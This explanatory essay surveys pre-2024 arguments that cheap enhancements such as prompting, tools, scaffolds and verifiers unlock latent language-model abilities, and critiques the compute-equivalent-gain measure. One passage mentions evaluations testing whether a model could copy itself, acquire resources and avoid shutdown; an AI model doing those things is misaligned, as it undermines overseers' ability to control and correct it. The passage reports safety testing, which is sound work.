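# Arguments before reasoning models that cheap post-training enhancements would unlock large capability gains

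## What is a post-training enhancement, and why might a trained model have unused ability?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions, write code or draft documents. Between 2020 and mid-2024, a number of researchers argued that such models could do much more than they showed in ordinary use. They thought better prompts, external tools, supporting software and a little extra training would unlock much of this unused ability at a small fraction of the cost of a new model. They all wrote before OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers.

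### How developers make a language model

Pretraining, the expensive part of training, comes first. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make the correct prediction slightly more probable. This happens an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, a base model may well produce a second question instead of an answer, because exam papers usually list one question after another.

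Developers therefore train the model further. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly.

Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. A longer answer uses more inference compute, and so does generating a hundred answers to the same question instead of one. Researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MultiArith and GSM8K are benchmarks made up of arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve.

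### The five kinds of enhancement

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model's results after its initial training, at a small fraction of the cost of that training. The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which compares very different techniques by the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The name is slightly misleading because developers use "post-training" for the further training described above, whereas several of these enhancements involve no training, and anyone with access to the model can apply them.

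Davidson and colleagues sort the techniques into five kinds. The first is tools. Toolformer, from 2023, is a fairly small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The second kind, prompting, changes only the text that goes into the model. A user might put a few solved problems before the real one, or ask for the reasoning step by step.

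Scaffolding is software built around a model to organise its work. AutoGPT, which surged in popularity in April 2023, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them in a memory and carry them out, then repeats the process. The model produces one piece of text at a time, so the loop keeps it working towards a goal that requires many pieces.

A fourth approach is to generate many solutions and choose among them. In a 2021 experiment, researchers had a model attempt 7,500 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned the same model to estimate whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 candidate solutions, and the fine-tuned model, called the "verifier", chose which to submit.

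The last kind is better data for fine-tuning. In one case from 2022, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those that worked. The improved model then wrote more puzzles. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the five kinds overlap. For instance, a scaffold often also generates several candidates and chooses among them.

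In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a draft that builds on the 2023 paper, Lifland, Becker and Campos count a technique as a post-training enhancement only if its one-time cost is at most 10% of the original training cost and it makes inference at most 100 times as expensive as usual. They call these numbers "very arbitrary" in a footnote, but the limits roughly match the costs of the surveyed techniques. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary of the paper by Epoch AI, the research institute where one of the paper's authors worked, puts the one-time cost always below 10% of pretraining and often below 0.1%, while inference sometimes becomes up to about 100 times more expensive. However, the table by Lifland and colleagues also includes the verifier, at 200 times the usual inference cost, and a tree-searching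 scaffold, at about 160 times, both above their limit.

Calling an enhancement "cheap" can mean that it takes little compute to train or that it takes little compute to use, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute used for pretraining, but using it multiplies the compute needed for every question. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem at all, since a single answer still takes little compute next to a training run. For a company with millions of customers, the added expense may rule the technique out.

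### One problem, two answers

A trained model may have unused ability for such techniques to release, partly because pretraining rewards likely text. A model whose training text contained thousands of worked solutions may have learned a good deal about how to solve problems, but the most likely text after a question is often a bare answer, or a wrong one.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The researchers ask a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt opens with a solved problem about tennis balls whose sample answer gives only the result, 11, the model wrongly answers 27. The researchers then change only the sample answer, so that it shows the working: two cans of three balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. With this prompt, the same model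 writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

The model was the same in both attempts, but the text its final answer depended on was different. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. In the first attempt, the model had to get from the question to the result in one step. In the second, it had already written the intermediate result, 3, before adding 6. Wei and colleagues call these written intermediate steps a chain of thought.

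They also tested two rival explanations. One was that the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer output allows, so they had it write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The other was that the reasoning only helps the model recall relevant facts, so they had it write the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as ordinary prompting. The steps seem to help because of their content and because they come before the answer.

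*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the solved examples from the prompt and added only the words "Let's think step by step". On MultiArith, the model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, it roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Those five words can hardly teach arithmetic, which suggests the model already had ability it wasn't using. The second tennis-ball answer is weaker evidence of this because it demonstrates a method, which the model might have learned from the prompt.

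OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model in that test, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions, so the skill might have come from the fine-tuning. Kojima and colleagues ran the same comparison on PaLM, a large Google model without such fine-tuning, and found gains of a similar size. PaLM's score rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. At least on these problems, pretraining had given the model an ability that ordinary questioning did not bring out. An ability that a trained model has but does not show under ordinary use is called a "latent capability", and getting the model to show it is called elicitation.

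A prompt helps only if the model already has the ability it draws on. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" did not improve answers to common-sense questions.

### What a score can and cannot establish

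A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. It shows only that the model failed with one prompt, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Kojima and colleagues gave a model problems in which a coin starts heads up, four people each either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Guessing yes or no should give about 50%. When they asked for the answer directly, the model scored 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another. Inability to solve the problem would not explain a score so far below chance. Most likely, many of the outputs contained no usable yes or no, and the second phrase fixed the form of the answers without making the model any better at the problem. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored about 90%.

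A near miss can also look like ignorance, because the GSM8K benchmark counts all wrong answers alike. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached a wrong answer on GSM8K. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right except for a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or a single missing step. In the other 54%, the model had misunderstood the problem or reasoned incoherently.

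Success at a task can prove that a model has an ability, but no number of failed prompts can prove that it lacks one. This helps those who suspect that models have unused abilities. But it also makes their claims impossible to refute, so readers should be wary of such claims and expect whoever makes one to demonstrate the ability.

A better score after fine-tuning does not prove that the model already had the ability. In one data enhancement that Davidson and colleagues survey, a model trained on programming puzzles it had written itself, and the only outside input was an interpreter's check of which solutions worked. In another, a small model called Orca learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and some of what it gained may well have been new to it. Both count as post-training enhancements because the term refers to the cost and timing of an improvement, regardless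 of where the ability comes from. Giving a model a web browser adds even more from outside, since the browser supplies facts that the model may never have learned.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, put the difficulty precisely. Fine-tuning may elicit a latent ability or teach a new one, and in both cases the model can start from the same score and improve with more data. Scores before and after training thus leave the matter open. Their proposal is to measure how much information the training had to put into the model:

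EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's error, in bits, on the first training example before it has learned from it, ℓ₂ is its error on the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average error on new examples. The difference, called the excess description length, is the part of the error that training removed.

Suppose two models begin with an error of 2 bits per example, meaning that they give the right answer a probability of one in four, and both end at 0.2 bits, a probability of 87%. The first drops to 0.2 after ten examples, so its excess is 10 × 1.8, or 18 bits. The second improves steadily over a thousand examples, so its excess is about 900 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first model's smaller excess makes it far more plausible that it already had the ability and only needed a hint.

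Experiments on fine-tuning fit this picture. In *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper on the same measure, a few bits of information, often from a single example, unlocked much of a model's best performance where it already had the relevant knowledge. Teaching a model something new took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) shows that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. However, quick early improvement is not conclusive evidence of unused ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model that is merely learning the expected answer format also improves fast at first, much like the coin-flip model with its second closing phrase.

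### The models that came next

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before it answers. The first was o1, which OpenAI released as a preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) described the o1 series as models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond".

OpenAI's o1 models had some familiar features. The training came after pretraining, and chain of thought and extra inference compute had both been in use for years. But the developers had trained the models to produce a chain of thought, whereas earlier users had asked for one in a prompt. The programmer Simon Willison warned in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), written on the day of the release, that the models were not simply the next step up from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. This left open whether they were the next enhancement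 in a series that researchers had been describing since 2020, or something else.

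## Who argued before 2024 that large gains were within cheap reach, and why?

Before 2024, researchers and bloggers made the case for large gains from cheap enhancements in pieces, usually while writing about something else, such as how to word a prompt, what AI might look like in 2026, or whether to publish test results. Nobody combined the pieces into a single theory. They made four arguments, and a reader can accept any one and reject the rest. The first is that models contain more knowledge than their answers reveal. The second is that the usual way of questioning a model prevents it from using that knowledge. The third is that few people had yet tried to get more out of the models, so easy gains probably remained. The fourth is a worry that unrealized gains accumulate and may arrive suddenly.

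### Models know more than they show

Before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, people usually fine-tuned a language model on examples to make it do a particular task. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a prompt alone, and early users soon noticed how much the wording mattered. Gwern Branwen, who wrote a long survey of GPT-3's abilities, reminded other users in July 2020 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means having the model generate an output. A reader copied the message into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. Branwen added that when GPT-3 had failed him, he had nearly always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3*, compared story openings from four slightly different prompts and drew the same lesson.

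Such reports come from people who kept trying until something worked, so they overrepresent successes. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, offered an argument and a small experiment. OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-3 did better when the prompt contained solved examples, and many readers concluded that the model was learning the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell doubted this because a few French sentences with English translations cannot teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from pretraining. They argued that the examples mainly serve to indicate which task the model should do, out of those it already knows. If so, a prompt without examples should work about as well, provided it makes the task clear.

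They tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. The scores are on the BLEU scale, where a higher number means the wording is closer to a human translation.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Labels "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
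| The same labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Sentence introducing a masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with two labels and no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples by more than five points. Adding one example to the labels lowered the score, because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. Given OpenAI's format without examples, the model often wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of attempting a translation, so the low score partly reflected a misunderstanding of the task.

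The result is less impressive when compared with OpenAI's published scores, which Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce. For the models they took to be Babbage and Curie, OpenAI had reported 31.6 and 31.4 with one example, and 36.4 and 38.3 with 64. No prompt without examples reached OpenAI's 64-example scores, and on the smaller model none reached its one-example score. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI might have changed its service since then, or used settings they didn't know about.

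The argument is weakest where it generalizes from translation to other tasks. Reynolds and McDonell had the time and money to test only translation, and a model trained on web text has seen a lot of relevant material for that task. Hidden skill at translation is weak evidence that the same model has hidden skill at, say, running a research project, and they don't estimate how much hidden skill there is. These writers also didn't predict how fast the gains would come. If the skills are already there, each one becomes available when somebody finds the right prompt, so one would expect many small jumps in no particular order.

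### One pass without notes or tools

Reynolds and McDonell also attributed some of GPT-3's failures to how it produces text. A model computes each token, or piece of output, in one run through its layers, called a forward pass. If the first token has to be the answer, as in a multiple-choice test, the model must solve the whole problem in one pass. GPT-3 did barely better than guessing on some sections of a large multiple-choice test, although its free writing suggested that it knew a lot. People can use scratch paper on such tests, but GPT-3 had to answer immediately, and Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this format partly explained its low scores.

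Reynolds and McDonell's remedy was to make the model write before it answered. They added openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", a year before Kojima and colleagues measured the effect of a similar phrase. A program marking the test can't predict when the reasoning will end, so they had GPT-3 calculate, after every token, how probable the words "Thus, the correct answer is" had become. When the probability peaked, they inserted those words and let the model finish the sentence.

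They did not measure whether this made answers more accurate, and in one of their own examples the answer is wrong. Asked to find f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x, the model writes out what looks like reasoning but concludes that the answer is 27. The correct answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 9 × 9. They also noted that a model that keeps reading its own output may drift away from the task.

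That drift plays a large part in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, posted it on 6 August 2021 and said he fully expected events to diverge from it. He compared a forward pass to a snap judgment, based on experience rather than reasoning. In his version of 2024, developers have models write notes to themselves between passes, but the models get distracted and often end up producing gibberish.

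In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2025, developers lose interest in making models bigger and concentrate on making them run longer before they answer. They do this with what he called "bureaucracies", programs that divide a task among many calls to a model, so that one part might compare prices while another handles the purchase. Developers then train the whole bureaucracy by reinforcement learning. By 2026, AI assistants are finally useful for serious work.

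Kokotajlo clearly thought the format was holding models back, but he is a weak example of someone who expected cheap gains. The developers in his scenario need years of tinkering, a further round of training whose cost he doesn't give, and models that already have trillions of parameters. He expected gradual progress, and his narrator, looking back from 2026, explains that the things people had hoped to do with GPT-3 "just took bigger and more advanced models".

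Others thought a little software might be enough to produce large gains. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes described tests of whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Her team wrote "a small amount of code" that let the model run programs, which made it more like an agent, a system that acts towards a goal by itself. Tests without that code would have revealed little about what the model could do with it.

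AutoGPT was popular, but it was a disappointing demonstration of the idea that cheap enhancements could make models much more capable. Paul Christiano, who had helped start ARC Evals, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, was still optimistic about such systems. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), he argued that agents built from language models were an unusually safe route to powerful AI because people can follow the separate steps.

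In the comments on Christiano's essay, a reader, habryka, objected that AutoGPT did not work. He knew of no fairly chosen task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. Another reader offered Voyager, a scaffold with which a language model plays Minecraft, as a counterexample. Its developers had tested it with parts removed and found that those parts mattered. The same reader argued that because training is expensive, somebody will often build a clumsy scaffold that does a task passably before any developer trains a model to do it well. Habryka accepted the example, but guessed that OpenAI would rely mostly on reinforcement learning and need only a light scaffold.

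Christiano expected the opposite. He was willing to bet that the gaps between snap judgments, chain of thought and tool use would keep widening, and he guessed that training a whole system on its final results would make "at most marginal differences". This disagreement shows where the argument from format is weak. A single pass may well be a severe handicap, but we can't infer from that whether overcoming it takes a few lines of code or a substantial new round of training.

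### Little effort had gone into using the models

In *Scale, schlep, and systems*, Ajeya Cotra argued that one might expect progress even without knowing which improvements would work, because hardly anyone had looked for them. She drafted the post with the journalist Kelsey Piper and published it on 10 October 2023 on her blog, *Planned Obsolescence*. "Schlep" is her word for the unglamorous work of making a model useful: writing better prompts, adding steps that check facts, collecting specialised data for fine-tuning, connecting tools, and building a product people can use.

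Cotra expected language models to bring major economic change over the next decade even if nobody ever trained a larger model than GPT-4 and training never became more efficient, because so much schlep remained to be done. She would not have been surprised if schlep alone made systems built on GPT-4-level models much more useful within five years. Many people were working on the problem, some at well-funded companies, and she expected the field to advance even if particular approaches failed.

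She based her case partly on the argument about format. A model that answers word by word, she wrote, is like a person who has to take an exam aloud on live television and can never go back. Chain of thought eases this constraint, and she doubted that it was a one-off trick. She suggested giving a model a text editor to revise its work, a separate channel for its thoughts, or days to spend on one question while it wrote notes to itself. She also cited a result in which models improved when they could output a symbol meaning "pause and think longer". However, Wei and colleagues' test with a row of dots showed that extra computation alone does not reliably help.

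Cotra's other main example was ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released InstructGPT, a model with the same basic technology. It was available through a web page full of technical settings, and mostly researchers used it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. This is good evidence that presentation and marketing can greatly increase how much people use a model, but it isn't evidence that the model had an unused ability to do harder things. "More useful" in Cotra's forecast covers both better presentation and greater ability.

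She wrote that scale had been by far the biggest factor in progress so far, and she presented schlep as a complement to larger models. Chain of thought, for example, helped larger models more, much as a scratchpad is more useful to a mathematician than to a six-year-old. On this view, a cheap technique and an expensive model each make the other more valuable, so any gain is partly due to the model.

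It is also doubtful that low effort had left easy gains available. According to Christiano, people discovered chain of thought independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He thought the technique spread slowly partly because access to GPT-3 was limited and partly because the technique did not yet work very well. If he is right, more effort in 2020 would have achieved little, because the technique needed a better model. LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, and AutoGPT also became popular before they worked in practice.

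Cotra expected gradual improvement over years, from many sources at once, and thought these sources might reinforce one another. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper warned against confusing gradual progress with slow progress. They thought that once AI systems could replace a laboratory's staff, developing vastly superhuman systems might take a year or less.

### Unused gains pile up

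Christiano drew a more worrying conclusion from the neglect of agents. If agents were weak because hardly anyone had invested in them, he wrote, the result was "dry tinder". Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and better agents would greatly improve what the models could do, then a small further investment in agents would produce a large improvement. Christiano called this an "overhang", a word AI researchers use for possible progress that could be released quickly. As the commercial rewards grew, companies would invest more in agents and make gains in a short time that might otherwise have been spread over several years.

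From this he drew an unusual piece of advice. His essay defended publishing the results of tests on agents, even though publication might help others to build better ones. An improvement made today is one that later investors can no longer make, so some of the time lost now comes back. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, although he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day was reasonable. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves and governments pay attention. If a day now is worth 1, the balance is:

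0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

The advantage and the disadvantage cancel out, so he called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents for this reason alone. The result is −1 with his lowest figure and +0.8 with his highest. These figures are admittedly guesses, and they determine whether the result is positive or negative.

Christiano's essay predicts a burst of capability gains only if the right agent design would make existing models transformative. He did not claim that it would, only that the case for his advice would be stronger if someone told him so. He also thought that technical factors would largely decide whether agents succeeded, more than the amount of money behind them. To the extent that this is true, there is less potential for a sudden burst than the spending figures suggest. And he expected general tricks such as chain of thought to matter less than the slow work of fitting models to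 particular jobs, which companies must do one product at a time.

An overhang also has to last until something triggers it. This is more plausible for an expensive technique that only a few companies can try than for a prompt, which anyone with access to the model can test on the day it is released. Thousands of users looking for improvements will tend to find the easy ones gradually.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the phrase "capabilities overhang" to describe how users kept discovering prompts, such as requests for step-by-step reasoning, that made existing models much better and exceeded their developers' expectations. This overhang is a gap between what a released model can do and what anyone has yet got it to do, whereas Christiano's was a gap in investment. One person may close part of the gap in use with a well-chosen sentence, which every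 other user can then copy with almost no effort.

The paper appeared in July 2023 with 24 authors, several of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not commit an author to every claim. They discussed how to regulate models that might become dangerous, and warned that "post-deployment enhancements", meaning changes made after a model's release, whatever the cost, can cause "unaccounted-for capability jumps". Their examples included fine-tuning, chain of thought, tools, scaffolds and prompts written by another model. They compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available, because better tools can improve the whole system even when the model itself hardly changes.

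Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought that a safety test before release was not enough. They suggested that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment, for instance every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. If tests found no severe risk but later enhancements might create one, developers might restrict who could obtain the model's weights and monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months. The authors advised against publishing the weights until doing so appeared sufficiently safe, because a developer cannot take them back.

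The evidence for the jumps was thin. The authors could point to better scores from prompts and tools, and to a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. That discovery shows that a model's behaviour can go unnoticed for years, but the behaviour was a fault, not a new capability. No enhancement had yet turned a harmless model into a dangerous one, and the authors judged that the models then in use did not appear to pose severe risks to public safety. The evidence may still be enough to justify a precaution, since a regulator needs only a serious possibility of harm. But the authors didn't estimate how large a jump might be, so it is hard to say whether a check every three months is excessive or far too infrequent.

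## How is an enhancement expressed as extra training compute?

To estimate the size of such jumps, researchers need a way to compare enhancements, and benchmark scores don't provide one. Gaining ten percentage points on MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, may be much harder than gaining ten on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Some benchmarks don't use percentages. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

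Davidson and colleagues therefore use training compute as a common unit, because models trained with more of it tend to do better on a wide range of tests, in a fairly regular way. They call an improvement expressed in this unit the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
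3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first: CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose a new prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. If a model would need five times as much training compute to score 50% with the old prompt, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5.

The definition assumes that developers spend their training compute in the best way. With a fixed budget, they can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text, and one balance gives the best results. If the larger model in a comparison was trained wastefully, C′ is too high and the enhancement looks better than it is.

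The third step is the difficult one because training a large model just to find C′ would be very expensive. Instead of running their own experiments, Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, mainly in two ways.

### A small model that beats a large one

When a paper reports that a small model with an enhancement outperforms a larger model without it, the larger model's training compute is a lower bound for C′. One example is the verifier mentioned earlier, which chooses among 100 candidate solutions. It comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which also introduced the GSM8K benchmark.

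The researchers used versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned a model on written solutions to the training problems. They went through the set only twice, because with more training the model's attempts became too similar to one another. The model then made 100 attempts at each problem, 750,000 in total, and a program marked each attempt by its final answer. The researchers trained the verifier on these marked attempts. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, where a model gives a single answer. All the models could use a calculator.

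The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. To turn this into a CEG, one needs the training compute of both models, which is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Every version of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters. Davidson and colleagues put this ratio at 26 and conclude that the CEG is greater than 26. Cobbe and colleagues equate the same result to roughly a 30-fold increase in model size. The difference is probably due to rounding. Dividing 175 billion by 6 billion gives about 29, but dividing by 6.7 billion, the more exact size of a GPT-3 model that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere, gives 26.

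This bound may not hold, because the large model was probably trained on too little text. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute. That gives about 1.1 trillion tokens for the largest GPT-3, nearly four times what it was trained on, and about 220 billion for the small one, fairly close to the actual 300 billion. With the same compute, developers could probably have trained a better large model, which might have beaten the small model with its verifier. The true CEG could then be below 26.

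The figure is also specific to one setup. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on only a few problems, it did not help. With the full training set, the small model's results improved as the number of candidate solutions rose to 400. They got worse beyond that, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

### A line through the scores

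If no small model beats a larger one, researchers have to estimate C′ from how scores rise with compute. Davidson and colleagues did this for an improved verifier from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023).

Cobbe and colleagues had used outcome supervision, marking a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was wrong. Lightman and colleagues instead used process supervision, paying people to mark each step up to the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 marks on solutions to 12,000 problems. The resulting verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities together, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with four steps at 95% and a fifth at 20% scores about 16%.

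With models based on GPT-4, this method solved 78% of 500 test problems from MATH. The researchers also ran a more controlled comparison on small models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. Paying people to mark these models' steps would have been too expensive, so the large verifier marked them instead.

Davidson and colleagues read the following scores from the paper's graphs. With outcome supervision, the small model solved about 52% of the problems and the large one about 72%, so 200 times the compute added 20 points. Process supervision added about 8 points to the small model's score. They then assumed that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. On that assumption, a gain of 10 points, half of 20, would take about 14 times the compute, because 14 × 14 is roughly 200. A gain of 8 points gives:

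CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

It is a coincidence that the gain in points and the CEG are both 8.

The estimate is very sensitive to the 20-point gain from extra compute because that number is in the exponent. If the extra compute had added 15 points, the same calculation would give a CEG of about 17, and if it had added 25, about 5. Any two scores fit a straight line, so these two cannot show whether the straight-line assumption is right. In their appendix, Davidson and colleagues ask for at least three model sizes to fit such a line.

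Compute alone also probably doesn't account for all 20 points. The large and small models differed in their fine-tuning data and in the number of solutions per problem used to train their verifiers. The large model's verifier was trained on solutions marked by a program that checked final answers. The small model's was probably trained on solutions marked by the large verifier, because Davidson and colleagues say they used the best outcome-based baseline, which was the one marked that way.

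The calculation also leaves out human labour, which made up most of the method's cost. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but they note that the labour was significant. Even at five seconds each, 800,000 marks would take more than 1,100 hours.

### When the CEG misleads

A high CEG can mean that an enhancement helps a lot, or that extra training compute helps very little. The table shows the CEG of the same 10-point improvement on four imaginary benchmarks, calculated as for process supervision.

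| Points gained from ten times the training compute | CEG of a 10-point improvement |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | about 3 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 100,000 |

As the first column approaches zero, the CEG approaches infinity. GSM8K was close to this case in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. By that estimate, any technique, however simple, that raised GPT-3 to 80% would have had a CEG of about 57,000.

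The formula produces nonsense if larger models do worse on a test. Davidson and colleagues applied it to chain-of-thought prompting on Aqua, a set of mathematics questions on which a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion. Their fitted line sloped downwards, so a better score corresponded to less compute. They got a CEG of 0.05, which they call meaningless. Taken literally, it means that the prompt was equivalent to removing 95% of the training compute.

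For some enhancements, C′ does not exist. A language model without tools can't buy something from a website, so no amount of training compute would match what a web browser adds. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for many scaffolds. They suggest comparing scaffolds with one another instead, but found little data for this.

A technique's CEG can also change with model size. Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score without an enhancement, and 12 points with it. A model trained with 1,000 units of compute scores 30 without the enhancement and 36 with it, so the CEG is about 4. With 100,000 units, the scores are 50 and 60, and the CEG is 10. A CEG measured on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to the CEG on the next generation of models.

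This also makes the definition ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute a model without the enhancement would need to match one with it, but one could instead measure how much compute the enhancement would save. In the example, a model with the enhancement needs only about 316 units to score 30, so the saving is a factor of about 3.2 rather than 4. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid and warn against mixing them.

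Later researchers who used the CEG to study improvements in training faced the same problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the version based on savings and replaces the single number with a function, f(C), whose value can change with the amount of compute. The new method needs compute C / f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates improvements that help at small scale from those that help substantially only with more compute. It is harder to measure how much this matters for the largest models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the question to future work.

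A CEG applies only to the test used to measure it. A verifier trained on school mathematics does not improve translation, whereas more pretraining usually improves both. An enhancement with a CEG of 26 on GSM8K therefore does not make a model as capable overall as one trained with 26 times the compute.

Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each technique's CEG on an "average task". They lowered the CEG from 26 to about 20 for the verifier and from 8 to 5 for process supervision, because both techniques seemed somewhat specific to mathematics. They guessed at these corrections and admitted that the average task was not well defined.

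### Whether to use the measure at all

By the time their draft came out in March 2024, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that the CEG "has serious flaws". They pointed out that it can become infinite where larger models do worse, and that some enhancements give a model qualitatively new abilities. For example, they doubted that even a future GPT-6 without internet access could beat GPT-4 with it at tasks that require acting on the internet.

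They also worried about using CEG over long periods of time. The meaning of "the same model with more compute" is fairly clear over a small range of compute, but not over several orders of magnitude. If developers may only add chips and change nothing else, their models will probably stop improving much, and the CEG of any enhancement will become enormous. If they may also adjust their training methods, somebody has to decide which adjustments still count as the same method.

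Lifland and colleagues still saw some value in the CEG for small changes, but tentatively recommended that future work focus on trends in raw performance. A researcher could keep one model fixed, add new techniques as they appear, and record its scores. They wanted to estimate how dangerous a published or stolen model might become as people found better ways to use it, and for that it is enough to know how well the model does at the dangerous task. But researchers cannot tell from raw scores whether a verifier for mathematics is a bigger advance than a web browser, or how either compares with a larger training run.

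Davidson and colleagues had already defended the measure in their December 2023 paper. They conceded that individual estimates were noisy, but argued that experiments could identify the most misleading ones, which researchers could then correct or leave out. They also thought that many uncertain estimates could be informative together, and that theirs showed cheap enhancements improving performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would.

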